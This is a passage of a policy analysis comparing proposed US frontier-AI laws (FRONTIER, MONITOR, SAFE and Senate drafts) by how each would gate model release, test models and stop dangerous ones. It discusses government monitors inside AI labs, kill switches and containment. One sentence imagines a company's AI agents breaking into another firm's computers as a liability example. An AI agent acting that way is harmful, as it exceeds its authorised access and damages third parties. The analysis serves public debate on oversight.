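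Trahan later revised the bill. Hashim and colleagues report that the new version doesn't preempt stronger state laws. It still relies on independent verifiers, gives the government power to block dangerous models and sets no binding federal safety standards. On that description, it remains a disclosure law under which a developer may release its model unless the government blocks it. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill, though Trahan says they are still talking. Removing the national standard he had promoted may have reduced Republican support for the bill.

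### Approval under the MONITOR Act

Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. It would create a licensing system in which a developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model. Like FRONTIER, it relies on independent verification organizations for testing.

This is prior approval under the silent-regulator test, because Alder can never lawfully release the model if the regulator never decides. Suppose Alder applies on 10 August, when its final tests end, and the regulator takes 90 days to approve the model. Alder can then release it on 8 November, 80 days late, which postpones about $110 million in sales.

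A clause letting developers release a model if the regulator misses a deadline could change that result. California's insurance law allows products to go ahead in that situation, even though its system is called prior approval. Hashim and colleagues describe no such clause in MONITOR. Without one, the wait for models would depend largely on the regulator's staffing, as it has for new chemicals at the EPA. Private verifiers could do much of the testing, but an official would still have to read their work and make a decision.

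In the autumn, Schiff had been considering a different kind of oversight, independent monitors inside AI companies. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), he described them as one of the most promising suggestions and wanted legislation to make them compulsory. A House proposal centers on the same idea, but its monitors would come from the government.

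### Government testing under the SAFE AI Act

Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and a discussion draft about two weeks later. The bill would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

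The test before internal use would affect Alder first. If the evaluators needed three weeks with a finished model, Alder's engineers would start using it on 22 June instead of 1 June. Evaluators already working in the building could shorten the delay by testing the model during training. They would also see how Alder used the model afterwards, which would help with the difficult question of when testing ends and internal use begins.

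SAFE could in effect require approval without using the word. If the law forbids a company to use a model until government staff have tested it, the company could wait indefinitely unless the law sets a deadline for the tests. If the law only gave evaluators a right to test, the company could go ahead if they didn't use it. Hashim and colleagues report the testing requirement and the power to block but mention no deadline, so on their account SAFE looks closer to prior approval than to notify-and-wait.

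Government testing could be practical. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, noted in a commentary on another proposal that there were only about five frontier labs. It thought a government-run assessment might be faster and more independent at that scale than building a private industry of assessors. The government would still have to hire evaluators.

To control how quickly AI improves, SAFE would also let CAISI require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models improve or on development inputs such as computing power. CAISI could also require them to keep people meaningfully involved. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research, in which AI systems design their successors without human researchers.

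Unlike a gate on release, such a limit applies throughout development. If Alder had to keep its computing budget below twice last year's, it could check this itself without waiting for an official. A limit on capabilities would be harder to follow, because Alder might not know how capable a model was until it had trained it.

The draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This would give developers a financial reason to be careful even when the government had found no problem. For example, a company whose agents broke into another firm's computers could not avoid liability merely by saying it hadn't intended the break-in.

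The bill's greatest weakness is that most of its measures would start only 18 months after it passes. If Congress passed it on 1 March 2027, they would begin on 1 September 2028, by which time a developer releasing a model every three months would have released six. The Secretary's emergency powers, however, would start almost immediately. Rep. Sara Jacobs described these as targeted powers for serious and immediate danger in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). She also called the federal rules "a floor – not a ceiling", so states could adopt stronger ones.

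The table compares the July version of FRONTIER with the other two bills.

| | FRONTIER, July text | MONITOR | SAFE draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act covered | Release, with regular reports on internal use | Release | Internal use and release |
| What the developer provides | A public report by release day | A model for verification and approval | A model for government testing |
| Waiting period | None | Until approval | Until the tests are done |
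| If the regulator is silent | The developer may release | The developer may not release | Probably no use or release until testing |
| Who judges adequacy | Auditors and licensed verifiers, on their own schedule | The regulator, relying on licensed verifiers | Government evaluators |
| Stop power | Emergency orders | Power to block, including by withholding approval | Power to block, and emergency orders |
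| Start | Emergency orders at once; frameworks after a year; verification a year after the first licence | – | Emergency orders almost at once; most other measures after 18 months |

### A mandatory evaluation without a veto

Some proposals require a government evaluation before a frontier model is released but don't let the evaluator block the release. One is *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, the policy blueprint that the Institute for Security and Technology commented on in June. It would require CAISI to do the evaluation, but the developer could release the model if CAISI missed its deadline.

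Suppose the deadline is 30 days and Alder submits its model on 10 August. If CAISI doesn't respond, Alder may release the model on 9 September. If CAISI finishes on 25 August, Alder may release it that day, 15 days earlier, even if CAISI concludes that the model can help a novice make a biological weapon.

This rule is a gate under the silent-regulator test, because Alder has to wait for CAISI or the deadline. But it is weaker than an ordinary notify-and-wait rule, which lets the regulator object. It guarantees the government only some time to look at the model. The institute wrote that the gate "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity", since an agency that can't keep up with releases will let the deadlines pass.

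The evaluation could still influence a release. A company that ignored a government warning would find it much harder to defend itself after a disaster, and officials could use the findings to justify an order under another law. The institute therefore thought liability for severe harm was what would give the blueprint's other duties consequences. It complained that the blueprint stated liability as a single principle and left others to write a workable standard.

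A bill can also weaken control over releases by limiting the government's existing powers. Critics made a related complaint about a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October 2026, saying it would make a dangerous release harder to stop. Anthropic has publicly supported powers to stop such releases, in its June statement on Fable 5 and in its October advice that California let courts block risky models. With that kind of stop power, a developer could release its model unless a judge had ordered otherwise.

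The July FRONTIER Act would create emergency orders and make them the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any other restriction based on that ground. This would protect companies from improvised orders, but if a court struck down the new procedure, officials would have no other way to restrict a model for that reason. An official who relied on a different danger, such as foreign spying, might avoid the limit.

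### The Senate draft and the bills' prospects

In September 2026, Reuters described a draft bill that senators were negotiating. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarises it as imposing a duty of care on AI companies, letting the government block unsafe models and overriding state AI laws. A duty of care requires a company to take reasonable precautions against harm and, like a release standard, leaves the first judgment to the developer. On this description, a developer could release its model at its own legal risk unless the government blocked it.

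A 2025 Senate bill from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal put more weight on testing, proposing a compulsory programme in the Department of Energy. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that developers above a compute threshold would have had to submit models for government testing before putting them on the market. Even if the bill didn't require a passing result, a developer could not have released a model if the department never tested it and the law set no deadline.

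In mid-September, Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). Senator John Kennedy was preparing a bill on an AI "kill switch", and Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The senators cited in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) did not expect any of these bills to advance. A kill switch is a way to shut down a model, so a law requiring one need not delay a release. A ban would not depend on a regulator's decision.

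The House also moved slowly. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that in August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, an original sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, pushed for a committee vote in September and, after the Hugging Face attack, for new language on containing models. By 17 September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

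As of early December, neither FRONTIER nor MONITOR has had a final vote, and SAFE is still a discussion draft. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The next Congress will be more favourable to Trahan and Schiff. Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

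That is enough to pass a bill in the House without Republican votes, but most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate. Even if every Democrat supported MONITOR, it would need four Republican votes there. Overriding a veto by President Trump would take 67 senators and 290 representatives if every member voted. SAFE is the only one of the three current bills with a Republican sponsor, Maloy.
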